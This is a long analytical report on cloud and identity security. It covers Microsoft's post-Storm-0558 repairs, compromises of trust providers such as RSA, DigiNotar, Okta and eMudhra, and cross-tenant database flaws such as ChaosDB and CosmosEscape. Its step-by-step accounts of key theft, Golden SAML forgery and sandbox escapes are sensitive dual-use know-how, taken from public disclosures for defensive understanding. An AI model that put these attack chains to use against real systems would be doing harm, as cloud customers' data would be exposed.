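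The SolarWinds campaign of 2020 is a possible earlier example. ProPublica reported in June 2024 that Microsoft had known for years about a flaw that Russian hackers later exploited in the campaign, and had refused to fix it. President Biden had ordered the Board to review SolarWinds first, but it never did. Smith told the hearing that the flaw was in an industry-wide login standard and that the hackers had first got in through another company's product. Magaziner quoted a former employee from the article, who said that people at Microsoft were promoted for releasing a "new shiny thing" and not for fixing security bugs.

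Smith accepted the Board's findings, but when asked, he denied its claim that Microsoft had drifted away from a 2002 email in which Bill Gates told staff to choose security over new features. He said Microsoft had hired so many security specialists that everyone else began to leave security to them. That explanation fits the mail developers' mistake and is more specific than the Board's, but it still attributes the problem to culture. In May 2024 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, sent staff much the same instruction as Gates had 22 years earlier, which suggests that the first one had lost its effect.

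Failures in several unrelated parts of the company are fairly good evidence that Microsoft had a general problem. The evidence that its culture was worse than its competitors' is weaker, because no one had examined theirs in the same way.

### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft had started its repairs before the Board reported. It launched the Secure Future Initiative in November 2023 and, SecurityWeek reported at the time, planned to move its signing keys into HSMs and onto confidential computing, so that they would stay encrypted even while in use. It expanded the programme after Midnight Blizzard and again after the Board's review. Smith told Congress that 16 of the Board's 25 recommendations applied to Microsoft, and that the company was acting on all 16 and on 18 objectives of its own. He put the effort at the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers.

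Microsoft also now ties a third of the individual performance part of senior leaders' bonuses to security. When Magaziner asked how much money that was, Smith guessed that the individual part came to 15 or 20 per cent of cash pay. Security would then determine about 5 to 7 per cent of cash pay, and a much smaller share of total pay once stock is included. Magaziner also pointed out that a cash bonus is hard to take back if a security lapse comes to light years later.

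The work on signing keys came early. In September 2024 Microsoft said that its consumer and enterprise identity systems now generated, stored and automatically rotated their token-signing keys in an HSM service, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report*. By April 2025 Microsoft had moved the consumer signing service onto confidential virtual machines and was moving the enterprise service too. If the signing service ever handles keys outside the HSM, these machines should keep the keys unreadable in a snapshot of the host's memory.

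Microsoft's November 2025 list of objectives covers most of the Board's mechanisms, though not always with a number.

| Mechanism | Progress Microsoft has reported |
|---|---|
| Isolated key storage | HSMs since September 2024; about 95% of enterprise signing machines on confidential computing by November 2025 |
| Automatic rotation | In place for token-signing keys since September 2024 |
| Common libraries | 90% of enterprise tokens for Microsoft's own applications in April 2025, over 94% in November |
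| Stateful tokens | "High coverage for critical tokens", with no figure |
| Per-customer keys | Keys divided up for "many key types", without saying whether by customer |
| Proprietary token data | Under way in June 2024 |
| Bound tokens | No objective of their own on the list |
| Linkable tokens | No objective of their own on the list |

These changes would make a repeat of the 2023 attack much harder, because an old key should no longer stay valid for years and a copy should be far more difficult to obtain. However, a figure of 94 per cent describes ordinary traffic, and an attacker would look for an application in the other 6 per cent. The 2023 attack succeeded through a single mail service with the wrong check.

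Other parts of the programme address the weaknesses behind Midnight Blizzard. Phishing-resistant multifactor authentication covered 92 per cent of employee accounts in April 2025. Microsoft reported that it covered 99.6 per cent of employees and devices that November and 99.97 per cent of user and device pairs in July 2026. The company had removed 6.3 million old or unused tenants by April 2025 and retired 1.4 million unused applications by July 2026. It had also isolated 98.7 per cent of the credentials that an intruder could use to move from one environment to another, up from about 94 per cent in April 2025. The number of automated detections on its systems rose from over 250 to over 350 between the last two reports.

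Progress on the programme as a whole looks slower. In April 2025 Microsoft counted 28 objectives, with five near completion and 11 showing significant progress. In November 2025 it still had five near completion, and 12 showing significant progress. Its July 2026 summary lists three at their target, three near completion and 12 showing significant progress. If the total is still 28, the other ten had not reached significant progress more than two and a half years after the launch. This may be partly because Microsoft has widened several objectives along the way.

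Neither the July summary nor the accompanying blog post gives new figures for signing keys. Microsoft's standard is to keep security logs for at least two years, whereas the Board had recommended keeping such records for the whole active life of a key and at least two years after it expires. In November 2025, 72 per cent of services met Microsoft's standard log format. Storm-0558 used a seven-year-old key, and if the group took it in the spring of 2021, two years of logs would not have reached back to the theft when Microsoft began investigating in June 2023.

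Nearly all of this evidence comes from Microsoft. In April 2024, before Microsoft had done most of the work, Rob Joyce, a Board member who had recently been the National Security Agency's director of cybersecurity, wrote that he had seen "significant effort" by the company to improve its foundations (Joyce's *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024)). The Board wanted CISA to check each year which recommended practices the major providers had adopted, and to publish the results, including any refusals to answer. The Board could not follow this up itself, because the government dissolved it in January 2025. Researchers have meanwhile found further serious flaws in Microsoft's identity and management services.

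### Engineers in China

None of the Board's eight mechanisms deals with the people who maintain a cloud. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for years used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. The rules allowed only US citizens or residents to handle the sensitive data on those systems, so Microsoft relied on "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who entered commands for the engineers. Many escorts lacked the technical skill to tell whether a command was harmful. ProPublica did not report that anyone had abused the arrangement.

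Microsoft said that it had followed the government's requirements and that the foreign engineers had no direct access to customers' data. Three days after the article appeared, it announced that engineering teams in China would no longer provide technical help for the Defense Department's cloud services. The escorts did stand between the engineers and the systems, which partly supports Microsoft's claim about direct access. But an escort who cannot understand a command provides little protection against a malicious one, and the HSMs and confidential machines that Microsoft was installing at the time would not necessarily have stopped such a command from copying a customer's files.

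## Attacks on companies that vouch for others, from RSA to DigiNotar

As far as anyone knows, the 22 organisations whose email Storm-0558 read in 2023 had made no mistake. They relied on Microsoft to verify who was logging in, and Storm-0558 had a Microsoft signing key. Microsoft was a central trust provider, a company whose statements about identity many others accept automatically. Other such providers include companies that make login tokens or run login services, and certificate authorities, which vouch for websites.

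An attacker who steals a secret from a supplier that many well-defended organisations trust may be able to get into all of them without defeating each one's defences separately. The intruder then looks like an ordinary user.

### RSA's seeds

RSA, a security company then owned by the storage maker EMC, sold a login system called SecurID. Each user carried a small fob showing a six-digit code that changed about once a minute, and typed the code together with a PIN. Ladkin (2021), in *The RSA Hack, Ten Years On*, explains that the computer the user is logging in to runs the same algorithm as the fob, so the two can agree on a code without being connected:

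code = H(seed, time, serial number), shortened to six digits

H is a public function based on AES, a standard cipher. The seed is a secret number that RSA put into the fob and also supplied for the customer's server. Anyone who has the seed can compute every code the fob will ever show, instead of having to guess among a million possible codes. RSA kept copies of the seeds it shipped, so a thief could get them from RSA without attacking a customer.

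In early 2011 intruders sent RSA employees an email about a "recruitment plan". The mail filter put it in the junk folder, but an employee opened it anyway, and the attached spreadsheet used a previously unknown flaw in Adobe Flash to give the intruders control of the computer. From there they reached the seeds. WIRED's *The Full Story of the Stunning RSA Hack Can Finally Be Told* attributes the theft to Chinese spies and describes how an RSA analyst, Todd Leetham, almost caught up with them after three or four days of tracking. RSA could follow the attack on its own network as it happened, which Pixel Envy's *Inside the 2011 RSA Breach* credits to good design, but it still lost the seeds.

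On 17 March RSA announced, in a statement reproduced by Sophos, that the stolen information could "reduce the effectiveness" of SecurID as part of a broader attack. RSA did not say what the intruders had taken, so the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, in *The RSA SecurID Problem* (2011), could only list possible scenarios, some serious and some not, as questions for customers to ask.

RSA's wording was defensible, because a thief also needed the user's PIN and had to know which fob the user carried. But spyware on the user's computer could capture the PIN and a code together. If the thief had 40 million seeds, about 40 would produce the captured code in that minute, and a second captured code would almost certainly identify the user's seed.

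Over the next couple of months, according to Good Enough Security (2011), reports emerged that hackers had tried to use the stolen secrets against at least three large defence contractors: Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and L-3 Communications. Lockheed and the National Security Agency both said the attackers had used RSA's seeds. Pixel Envy treats this episode as an example of how hard accurate attribution can be.

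In June RSA said it would replace its customers' fobs, which numbered about 40 million. Darknet (2011) took this as an admission that SecurID now protected customers from those hackers no better than a password. RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, said the company had withheld details to avoid showing the hackers how to carry out further attacks. That is a weak excuse if the hackers already had the seeds, because the algorithm was public and it was the customers who lacked the information.

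*Good Enough Security* puts RSA's direct costs at $66 million or more. That is only about $1.65 per fob if RSA replaced all 40 million, so it probably replaced far fewer or left customers to pay much of the cost.

### DigiNotar

When a browser connects to a bank's website, it must check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor intercepting the connection. The website presents a certificate, signed by a certificate authority, that links its name to a public key. Browsers come with a list of trusted authorities, and in 2011 nearly any authority on the list could vouch for any website. A website's visitors therefore depended on the most careless authority on the list, even if the website had never dealt with it.

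DigiNotar was a Dutch authority that issued certificates for websites and for the Dutch government. After an intruder got in, the security company Fox-IT examined 265 of its systems. According to the final report of that investigation, *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the intruder entered through public web servers on 17 June 2011, moved into the office network, and on 1 July reached the secure network that held the certificate servers. The intruder first tried to make false certificates on 2 July and first succeeded on 10 July. The investigators identified 531 false certificates and warned that the list was incomplete. *Analysis of ‘Operation Black Tulip’*, by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, refers to hundreds of websites, but the 531 certificates carried only 53 different website or other names.

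DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a hardware security module (HSM), but the intruder controlled the servers that could request signatures from it. The HSM would sign only while a key was active, and DigiNotar had almost no records of when staff had activated keys with their smartcards. Some servers had been signing routine lists automatically, which suggests that their keys were active and also available to the intruder. DigiNotar also had unpatched software, missing antivirus protection and passwords that were easy to brute-force, according to SC Magazine's report on Fox-IT's interim findings.

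DigiNotar discovered part of the fraud itself. An automatic test compared the certificates it had issued with its office records, but the test had stopped working. When the test ran again on 19 July, it showed a mismatch, and staff revoked the false certificates they could find but missed one for Google's websites. DigiNotar kept its server logs on the same machines that the intruder controlled, and investigators found signs of tampering.

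In August someone used the Google certificate to spy on people in Iran. The attackers probably fed false answers to the servers that translate website names into network addresses, sending users to fake Google sites that could capture their passwords. Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 298,140 affected network addresses, 95 per cent of them in Iran. They call this a very rough guide to the number of users, because several users can share an address and one user can have several. The count comes from DigiNotar's own server for checking whether certificates were still valid, so the company was receiving traces of the attack while it was happening.

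A Gmail user exposed the false certificate on 28 August by posting a warning from Chrome on a Google support forum. Google had programmed Chrome to make extra checks on certificates for Google's own sites. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day, but it could not show that there were no others. Some false certificates might have carried the same serial numbers as real ones. On 3 September the Dutch government withdrew its trust in everything DigiNotar had issued. Most browser makers that still trusted DigiNotar then did the same. A court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September.

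### Certificate Transparency

Google engineers designed Certificate Transparency so that a false certificate could no longer circulate for weeks without the website's owner having a way to find out. It works through public logs:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a draft to several logs.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish the entry soon.
3. The authority attaches the timestamps, and browsers that enforce the system reject a certificate without them.
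4. Website owners search the logs for certificates in their name that they did not order.

The design also makes it hard for a log's operator to cheat. The log computes a digest of each certificate, then a digest of each pair of digests, and so on up to a single digest that the operator signs. Removing or altering any entry changes that final digest. To prove that a log of n certificates contains a particular one, the operator supplies only about log₂ n digests, or 30 for a billion certificates. If the operator shows different versions of the log to different people, they can find out by comparing the signed digests.

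Certificate Transparency does not stop anyone from obtaining a false certificate, and two incidents in autumn 2026 tested how much it helps. In the first, attackers took over the registries for the country domains of Ghana, Sierra Leone and American Samoa, changed the address records of websites there, and used that control to obtain certificates. The Hacker News' *Attackers Hijack .gh, .sl, and .as Registries to Obtain Certificates* (2026) counts 12 for Google and YouTube domains, and CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* reports 32 in all from the logs. Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026) finds no reason to blame the authorities that issued them. Chrome blocked the certificates for Google's sites, and its staff then used the logs to find and block certificates for other victims, a search that nobody outside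 DigiNotar could have made in 2011.

The second incident is the closest recent parallel to DigiNotar. On 17 October 2026 a researcher reported that anyone could work out the private keys of eight intermediate certificates belonging to eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority. An authority uses its main "root" key sparingly, to certify intermediate keys that do the everyday signing. Keys must be made from large random numbers, but eMudhra had made these eight with almost no randomness. An attacker could recover the keys from the public certificates in under a second, according to Markovic (2026), in *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone*. Guarding the keys better would not have helped, because an attacker didn't need access to eMudhra's computers.

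*eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a public warning page about the flaw, dates the weak keys to April 2025, so they were exposed for about 18 months. The researcher, who goes by Wayne, signed a short message with all eight keys as proof. Chrome and Firefox blocked the certificates the day he reported them, Apple did so two days later, and Microsoft the day after that.

The logs contained no certificates issued under the eight intermediates. Browsers that enforce Certificate Transparency would have rejected any unlogged certificate, so attackers could not have used the keys against those browsers. These logs give much better assurance than DigiNotar's tampered logs could. But many other programs do not check whether a certificate was logged, including many of the command-line tools and programming libraries that companies use to send data and commands to a cloud. Nobody knows whether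 attackers used the keys against these programs.

eMudhra (2026) described the incident as involving a specific set of intermediate certificates. Google was not convinced that the problem ended there. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) explains that Chrome had removed one eMudhra root and would phase out the other, because the company had not answered questions about its handling of keys convincingly. By then eMudhra had announced that it was leaving the website certificate business. It had won browsers' trust in 2018, according to MK, in *How eMudhra became part of the internet's trust system*.

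### SolarWinds and Golden SAML

A cloud can also accept statements of identity that a customer issues itself. Many organisations run a login server on their own premises, often using Microsoft's Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS). When an employee logs in, the server writes a statement in the SAML format, signs it with the organisation's private key and passes it to the cloud, which checks the signature.

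An intruder who gains control of an organisation's login server can copy its private key and sign login statements for any user, from anywhere. A forged statement also gets past multifactor authentication, because the cloud relies on the organisation's server to check the user. This technique, which researchers call Golden SAML, works against any cloud that accepts the organisation's logins, including Amazon's. Each stolen key gives access to only one organisation's accounts, whereas the Microsoft key that Storm-0558 used could open almost any Exchange Online mailbox.

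Russian state hackers used the technique in the SolarWinds campaign, which became public in December 2020. They hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network-management software, and customers installed the updates because they trusted the supplier. This gave the hackers a way into many networks at once, and in some they then forged logins to the cloud. Microsoft's Brad Smith told the Senate that they had used Golden SAML in 15 per cent of the 60 cases Microsoft had then identified, or about nine. He said there were certainly other victims.

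Andrew Harris, a former Microsoft security specialist, told ProPublica that he had found the weakness years earlier. By his account, the company's security response centre declined to act because an attacker would first have to control a server on the customer's premises. Harris then proposed telling customers to switch off "seamless" single sign-on, which let staff log in once for both office and cloud systems. He says a product manager objected that a public warning would alert attackers, and that the change could hurt Microsoft's bid for a huge Pentagon contract. Harris left in August 2020. After the attack, Microsoft advised customers to disable the feature.

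Harris now works for CrowdStrike, a Microsoft competitor, but three former colleagues remembered his complaints, a New York Police Department official confirmed that Harris had warned him, and Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings. The central point also doesn't depend on Harris, because the security firm CyberArk published the technique in 2017, and Smith acknowledged in writing that Microsoft knew of it from then on.

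Microsoft's defence that its assessment matched the industry consensus has some merit. When CyberArk described the weakness to a group of researchers from several companies, most dismissed it. Microsoft also argues that the SAML standard has no "inherent vulnerabilities", according to SC Magazine. That seems narrowly right, since the signatures worked as intended for whoever held the key. But Microsoft was selling the cloud as the safest place for a customer's data while its own product made that safety depend on a server in the customer's office. Customers needed to know that, and Microsoft could have told them without changing the standard.

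### Okta's support desk

Okta runs logins for more than 18,000 organisations. In 2023 intruders reached some of its customers without stealing a signing key or breaking into the login service. Okta's support staff sometimes asked customers for a HAR file, a recording of the traffic between a browser and a website. Such a file can contain a session token, which keeps a user logged in and works for anyone who holds it.

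*Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023) gives Okta's account of the breach. An employee had signed in to a personal Google account on a work laptop and saved the password for a support-system account in that Google account. Intruders probably got the password by breaking into the Google account or the employee's personal device. Between 28 September and 17 October, they opened files belonging to 134 customers and took over sessions at five of them.

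The password company 1Password reported suspicious activity to Okta on 29 September, and the security company BeyondTrust did the same on 2 October. Okta at first suspected malware or phishing at 1Password. Its investigators missed the downloads for 14 days because they were checking records of files opened through support cases, and the intruders had used a different menu that produced a different kind of record. They found the account only after BeyondTrust gave them a suspicious network address on 13 October. The Cloud Security Alliance adds that Cloudflare, another victim, traced an attack to Okta on 18 October and alerted the company. In Okta's timeline, Okta "identifies" Cloudflare as a target the next day.

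Okta first said that the breach affected fewer than one per cent of its customers. That was correct for the support files, but at the end of November the company admitted that the intruders had also taken the names and email addresses of nearly all its support users, as Krebs on Security (2023) reported. Okta says an outside forensic firm later found no further malicious activity. The company now lets customers end a session if its network address changes. US agencies have since finalized their draft guidance on such thefts, which covers the forgery, theft and misuse of tokens, according to *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (Pogorelec, 2026).

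### The claimed link to Storm-0558

The Cyber Safety Review Board suggested that Storm-0558, the group behind the 2023 Microsoft theft, had been targeting central trust providers for much longer. The board wrote in its summary that "industry links" the group to the RSA theft and to Operation Aurora, the 2009 campaign against Google and other companies.

The Board's evidence is thinner than that wording implies. Google's threat analysts linked "at least one entity" associated with Storm-0558 to the group responsible for Aurora and RSA, but the Board doesn't say whether the entity was a person, a company or a piece of equipment. It cites a meeting with Google for the Aurora link and an anonymous source for the RSA link. Microsoft, which has tracked Storm-0558 closely, has "high confidence" that it operates as a distinct group. Microsoft was comparing it with other Chinese groups active today,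 however, so its finding doesn't rule out a member, supplier or history shared with the group behind Aurora and RSA.

The Aurora group looked for the source code of login systems, the engineers who wrote it and the places where companies kept keys for login cookies. Storm-0558 searched Microsoft's documents for much the same kind of information in 2021. This resemblance is weak evidence that the two groups are the same, because any capable spy service would want these things. Some connection still seems more likely than not, because Google had its own records of Aurora to compare. But outsiders cannot check it, and it would be a mistake to treat the three thefts as the work of one team.

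### Dropping a certificate authority and dropping a cloud

| Case | What the attackers used or could have used | Who first raised the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| RSA, 2011 | Seeds that worked for the life of a fob | RSA's analysts |
| DigiNotar, 2011 | Long-lived signing keys, through an HSM | DigiNotar for some certificates, a Gmail user for Google's |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | A trusted update, then customers' signing keys | FireEye, a security company that was also a victim |
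| Okta, 2023 | A saved password, then session tokens | 1Password, a customer |
| eMudhra, 2026 | Eight signing keys, weak from the start | An outside researcher |

In most of these cases, a secret stayed useful for months or years, many organisations accepted whatever it signed or unlocked, and an outsider noticed the attack late. RSA itself spotted the intruders early, but they still stole the seeds. The session tokens stolen from Okta were short-lived and each covered a single user, which is probably one reason the attackers got into only five customers' accounts.

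The consequences for the companies differed much more. Browser makers could drop DigiNotar within days because a few of them could decide for nearly everyone, and because websites could buy equivalent certificates elsewhere. The change was still difficult for the Dutch government. DigiNotar's certificates for government services were not revoked until 28 September, and the tax administration kept using some of its DigiNotar certificates after that, with extra precautions. RSA and Okta were harder to replace, and both survived.

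A hyperscaler is harder still to drop. No browser maker can switch off Azure for everyone, and a customer that wants to leave has to move its data, rebuild its software and find the same capacity elsewhere, perhaps while still paying for capacity it had committed to buy. Losing a key could put a certificate authority out of business, but Microsoft kept running email for government departments after thieves stole one of its keys and read those departments' messages. Microsoft could not explain how the key was stolen.

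## Separation between customers in managed databases

An intruder with a stolen signing key can pose as somebody else's user. In a shared cloud, an attacker can also start as an ordinary customer and look for a way from their own account into another customer's. A defect in the provider's system that allows this is called a cross-tenant flaw. Researchers have found some of the most serious ones in managed databases, where the provider runs the database software for its customers.

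### How a managed database works

Customers use a database by sending it queries, such as a request for every order placed last week. In a managed database, these queries run on machines that the provider operates inside its own network. Some services give each customer a separate virtual machine. Others pass many customers' queries through a shared gateway, which interprets each query, fetches the data from wherever it is stored and returns the answer.

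The gateway needs a credential to fetch a customer's data. Engineers can limit the gateway to the credential the customer sends with each query. It is often more convenient to let the gateway look up credentials for any account it serves, but then anyone who takes over the gateway can look them up too.

Security engineers use the term "blast radius" for how much an attacker can reach after compromising one component or key. The gateway's blast radius is a single database if it can obtain only that database's key, but the whole service if it can obtain every customer's key, however carefully customers guard their own copies.

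Many providers sell managed versions of PostgreSQL, a free database program that predates cloud computing. Its administrator, or "superuser", can do anything, including run commands on the machine underneath. Customers expect some of these powers, but a provider can't safely grant them all on its own machine. Wiz's *The cloud has an isolation problem* describes how each provider modified or configured PostgreSQL to grant only some of them, and how the changes introduced flaws. At several providers, Wiz's researchers could turn these partial powers into full ones and run commands on the provider's machine. The access this gave them to other systems and data varied greatly between providers.

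### ChaosDB

Cosmos DB is Azure's flagship database service. Each account has a primary key, a long-lived secret that lets its holder read, change and delete everything in the account. In 2019 Microsoft added Jupyter notebooks, web pages where customers can write and run code on their data. In February 2021 it began turning the feature on by default.

That August, Nir Ohfeld and Sagi Tzadik of Wiz found a route from their own notebook to other customers' primary keys. They called it ChaosDB. Wiz's *ChaosDB explained* sets out the steps:

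1. Notebooks ran most code with few privileges, but they ran code in the C# language with full administrator rights inside the container.
2. Firewall rules kept the notebook away from certain internal addresses. Microsoft had put those rules inside the same container, so the researchers could delete them.
3. One of the forbidden addresses belonged to a service that supplies Azure machines with their settings. It gave the researchers 25 certificates and the matching private keys, many of them for Cosmos DB's own infrastructure.
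4. With one certificate they logged in to the software that managed the local group of servers, part of Cosmos DB's control plane. It listed more than 500 accounts and their encrypted primary keys.
5. With another certificate they could decrypt those keys.

The certificate from step 4 also worked on management panels in other regions, which Microsoft had left reachable from the internet. The researchers logged in to more than 100 of these panels. According to Wiz's *How we broke the cloud with two lines of code* (2021), they used only six of the 25 secrets and believed they could nearly have taken over the entire service. An attacker who had copied the certificates could have continued from anywhere, without returning to the notebook.

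Wiz reported the flaw on 12 August. Microsoft turned off the notebook feature within 48 hours and had revoked some of the credentials by 16 August. Hellard's *Microsoft Azure flaw exposed 'thousands' of customer databases* reports that Microsoft apparently could not change customers' primary keys itself. Customers' applications use these keys to connect, so a sudden change would have cut them off. Microsoft told more than 30 per cent of Cosmos DB customers to replace their keys by hand.

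Wiz's *ChaosDB* argues that Microsoft notified too few customers. Microsoft told only those who were exposed during the roughly week-long research, although the flaw had been exploitable for at least several months. Customers who had never opened a notebook could also have had their keys stolen. The notebook feature switched itself off after three days if nobody used it, but an attacker who took a key during those three days could have kept using the key afterward. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2021) encouraged users to assess their exposure and consider replacing their keys.

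Microsoft's *Update on the vulnerability in the Azure Cosmos DB Jupyter Notebook Feature* (2021) states that neither outsiders nor researchers accessed customer data through the flaw. Wiz wrote that it had gained unrestricted access to several thousand customers' databases. The two accounts can both be right if Wiz's researchers obtained the keys but did not use them to read customers' data.

### ExtraReplica

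After ChaosDB, Wiz looked for other services that ran each customer's database on a machine inside the provider's internal network, and chose Azure Database for PostgreSQL Flexible Server. Wiz used a bug in Microsoft's changes to PostgreSQL to run commands on its own database server. From there it could connect to a server belonging to a different Azure account, even when that server's firewall was set to refuse all connections.

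The researchers still had to log in. Azure keeps standby copies of some databases. It makes them with a special "replication" account that can copy a whole database. That account logs in with a certificate. The server checked that a recognised certificate authority had signed the certificate, and that the name on it matched a pattern made up of the account name, an identifier unique to the server and an Azure domain.

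The pattern mistakenly allowed any text after the Azure domain. The researchers could therefore append their own domain and buy a certificate for the resulting name from an ordinary certificate authority, which correctly confirmed that they owned the domain. The database server then accepted them as the replication account. They found the unique identifiers in the public Certificate Transparency logs.

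ExtraReplica, as Wiz called the flaw, was more limited than ChaosDB. An attacker could read databases but not change them, and customers who had chosen private network access were safe, though public access was the default. The attacker's database had to be in the same Azure region as the target's, but an attacker could rent one in any region the target used. Wiz demonstrated the attack on its own databases, and Microsoft did not say how many customers were vulnerable.

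Wiz reported the flaw on 11 January 2022. Microsoft had corrected the name check and isolated customers' virtual machines from one another by 13 January, according to its *Azure Database for PostgreSQL Flexible Server Privilege Escalation and Remote Code Execution* (2022). The company finished the remaining repairs on 25 February and said nobody had used the flaw to access customer data. Isolating the machines was probably the more valuable repair, since it should also protect customers if someone makes another mistake in the login check.

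### CosmosEscape

In November 2025, Wiz, which Google's parent company now owns, reported a flaw that exposed every database in Cosmos DB. Wiz's researchers had some help from an AI system.

Cosmos DB accepts queries in several languages, including Gremlin, which is for networks of linked records, such as who knows whom. Wiz's *CosmosEscape* explains that Microsoft's software translated each Gremlin query into code for the company's .NET platform and ran it in a sandbox, a restricted environment that should have allowed only Gremlin operations. The restrictions did not fully account for reflection, a feature that lets a running program find and use other code by name. By sending specially written queries to their own database, the researchers broke out of the sandbox and could run commands on the shared gateway.

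The gateway connected to customers' databases, which were stored elsewhere, using each account's primary key. It obtained that key when needed by using a signing key. The researchers found that the signing key worked for any Cosmos DB account, in every region and for every query language, through addresses open to the internet, and they named it the Cosmos Master Key.

The master key also gave access to a directory of the accounts in each region. An attacker could have searched it for a particular organisation, fetched that organisation's primary keys and then read or changed its data. Restricting accounts to private network access, which had protected customers from ExtraReplica, did not protect them here because the gateway itself enforced that restriction.

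Microsoft's own databases were exposed in the same way. Entra ID, Teams and Copilot all store data in Cosmos DB, though Wiz described the risk to them as potential and did not report attacking them. Entra ID matters most for other customers because it handles organisations' logins. If any of its Cosmos DB databases controlled which users could log in or what they could do, an intruder who could change those databases might have gained access to many other services. Neither Microsoft nor Wiz has said what the databases contained.

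An AI developer is unlikely to keep model weights in Cosmos DB, which is designed for large numbers of small records. It might well keep other sensitive data there. Microsoft (2026) names OpenAI among the organisations featured at its Cosmos DB conference that year.

Microsoft blocked the Gremlin route on 22 November, two days after the report. Removing the master key took until July 2026, and Wiz published its findings on 30 July. InfoQ's *Wiz Discloses CosmosEscape, and Practitioners Debate What Customers Could Have Done* (2026) relays one explanation for the delay, which is that the gateway needed the master key to handle ordinary requests, so Microsoft had to rebuild the service's credential management while customers and Microsoft itself kept using the service. For more than seven months, any other way into the gateway could have led to the same key, at least in regions still waiting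 for the repair. Microsoft said it had tested extensively for similar routes and found none.

Microsoft also said it had reviewed access logs and found no unauthorised activity beyond the researchers' tests, and that nobody had accessed customer data. The value of that statement depends on how far back the logs go, and according to InfoQ, neither company has said what period the review covered or how long the flaw had existed. In SC Media's *Critical Azure Cosmos DB flaw risked cross-tenant compromise*, Trey Ford of the security company Bugcrowd pointed out that the repair, the investigation and the assurance all came from one vendor.

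### Similar first steps at other providers

In December 2021 Gafnit Amiga, of the security company Lightspin, found a flaw in Amazon's managed PostgreSQL databases. AWS had installed an add-on for reading the database's logs, with a check that limited which files it could open. PostgreSQL makes that check optional, so a customer could remove it and read other files on the machine. Amiga found temporary credentials for an internal AWS service and confirmed that they were valid, but went no further.

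Security Boulevard's *AWS RDS Vulnerability Leads to AWS Internal Service Credentials* (2022) describes this as gaining access to the internal service. AWS's *Reported Amazon RDS PostgreSQL issue* (2022) disputes this, stating that the credentials worked only for the researcher's own group of database machines and gave no access to internal services or other customers. Amiga did not test what the credentials allowed, so AWS's statement is the only evidence that their reach was this limited. AWS patched the newest versions within five days and had fixed all supported versions by March 2022.

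Wiz's researchers got further into the machine at Google Cloud SQL. Google had changed PostgreSQL so that customers could transfer ownership of a table to other accounts, including Google's own administrator account. Some functions attached to a table run with the table owner's permissions, which let the researchers run commands as that administrator. They then broke out of their container and took control of the virtual machine underneath. Shortly afterwards, Google's security team emailed them. It was the first time in a year of such research that a provider had caught them.

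Wiz attributes the relatively small impact at Google to strict separation between customers. However, Wiz describes no attempt to go further after the email, so that separation was not fully tested. *GCP CloudSQL Vulnerability Leads to Internal Container Access and Data Exposure* (Balassiano and Shaty, 2023) later reported another flaw in the same service.

Google also had a cross-tenant flaw in Looker Studio, its tool for building reports from databases. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Zero-Click Cross-Tenant SQL Injection Vulnerability Through Stored Credentials* (2025) explains that when a viewer copied a report, the copy kept the owner's stored database credentials. The viewer could then run their own commands on the owner's database. The attack only worked through reports the attacker could view, so its reach was much smaller than that of CosmosEscape.

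At IBM, an intruder could have reached every customer of the PostgreSQL service by tampering with the software that IBM installed for them. Wiz's *Hell's Keychain* (2022) describes how researchers took over their own database and found an access token on its machine. They used the token to get a password for IBM's store of software packages, and the packages' build history contained credentials for the servers where IBM kept the components. The database machine should not have been able to connect to those servers, but it could. The researchers created a few files there, which showed that they could have overwritten software destined for every database in the service.

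IBM's security team had noticed them scanning its internal network and let them continue. IBM fixed the flaws and said it had no indication that anyone else had exploited its systems.

A breach of Alibaba's managed PostgreSQL services could have spread similarly far. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud PostgreSQL Databases* (2023) reports that two flaws found by Wiz could have exposed other customers' databases and allowed a supply-chain attack on the services. Wiz reported the flaws in December 2022, and Alibaba deployed mitigations in April 2023.

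| Service | What the researchers first took over or read | What they could reach from there | Blast radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Cosmos DB, 2021 | Their own notebook | Keys to the service's management software | Several thousand customers, possibly nearly the whole service |
| Azure PostgreSQL, 2022 | Their own database server | Other customers' servers, which had a faulty login check | Reading any database with public network access |
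| Azure Cosmos DB, 2025 | A shared gateway | A key that worked for every account | Every database |
| AWS PostgreSQL, 2021 | Files on their own database server | Credentials for their own database machines, according to AWS | Their own databases |
| Google Cloud SQL, 2022 | Their own database server | No other customers' data, as far as Wiz reported | Their own database |
| IBM PostgreSQL, 2022 | Their own database server | Servers that supplied software for all customers | Potentially every database in the service |

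In the PostgreSQL cases, the providers had made much the same initial mistake, and some of Wiz's code for exploiting it worked on more than one of them. How much an attacker could then reach depended on which secrets the compromised machine could obtain and which other machines it could contact. A credential for one customer's databases is of little use to an attacker who already controls them. At Azure and IBM, engineers had left shared networks or powerful credentials accessible from these machines, perhaps because they did not expect a customer to be able to run commands on them.

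Wiz recommends assuming that customers can take over any machine that runs their code. The provider should put a strong, thoroughly checked barrier around each customer's machine and keep powerful credentials outside it. This is safer than relying on the database software to contain every query, because engineers keep adding features to that software.

A shared fix to PostgreSQL might have left attackers with fewer first steps. Wiz contacted more than a dozen vendors, and Google offered to contribute its own protections to the PostgreSQL project so everyone could use them, but the project's community was not enthusiastic. Aiven, a managed database company, published its protections separately.

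### What the second Cosmos DB flaw shows about repair

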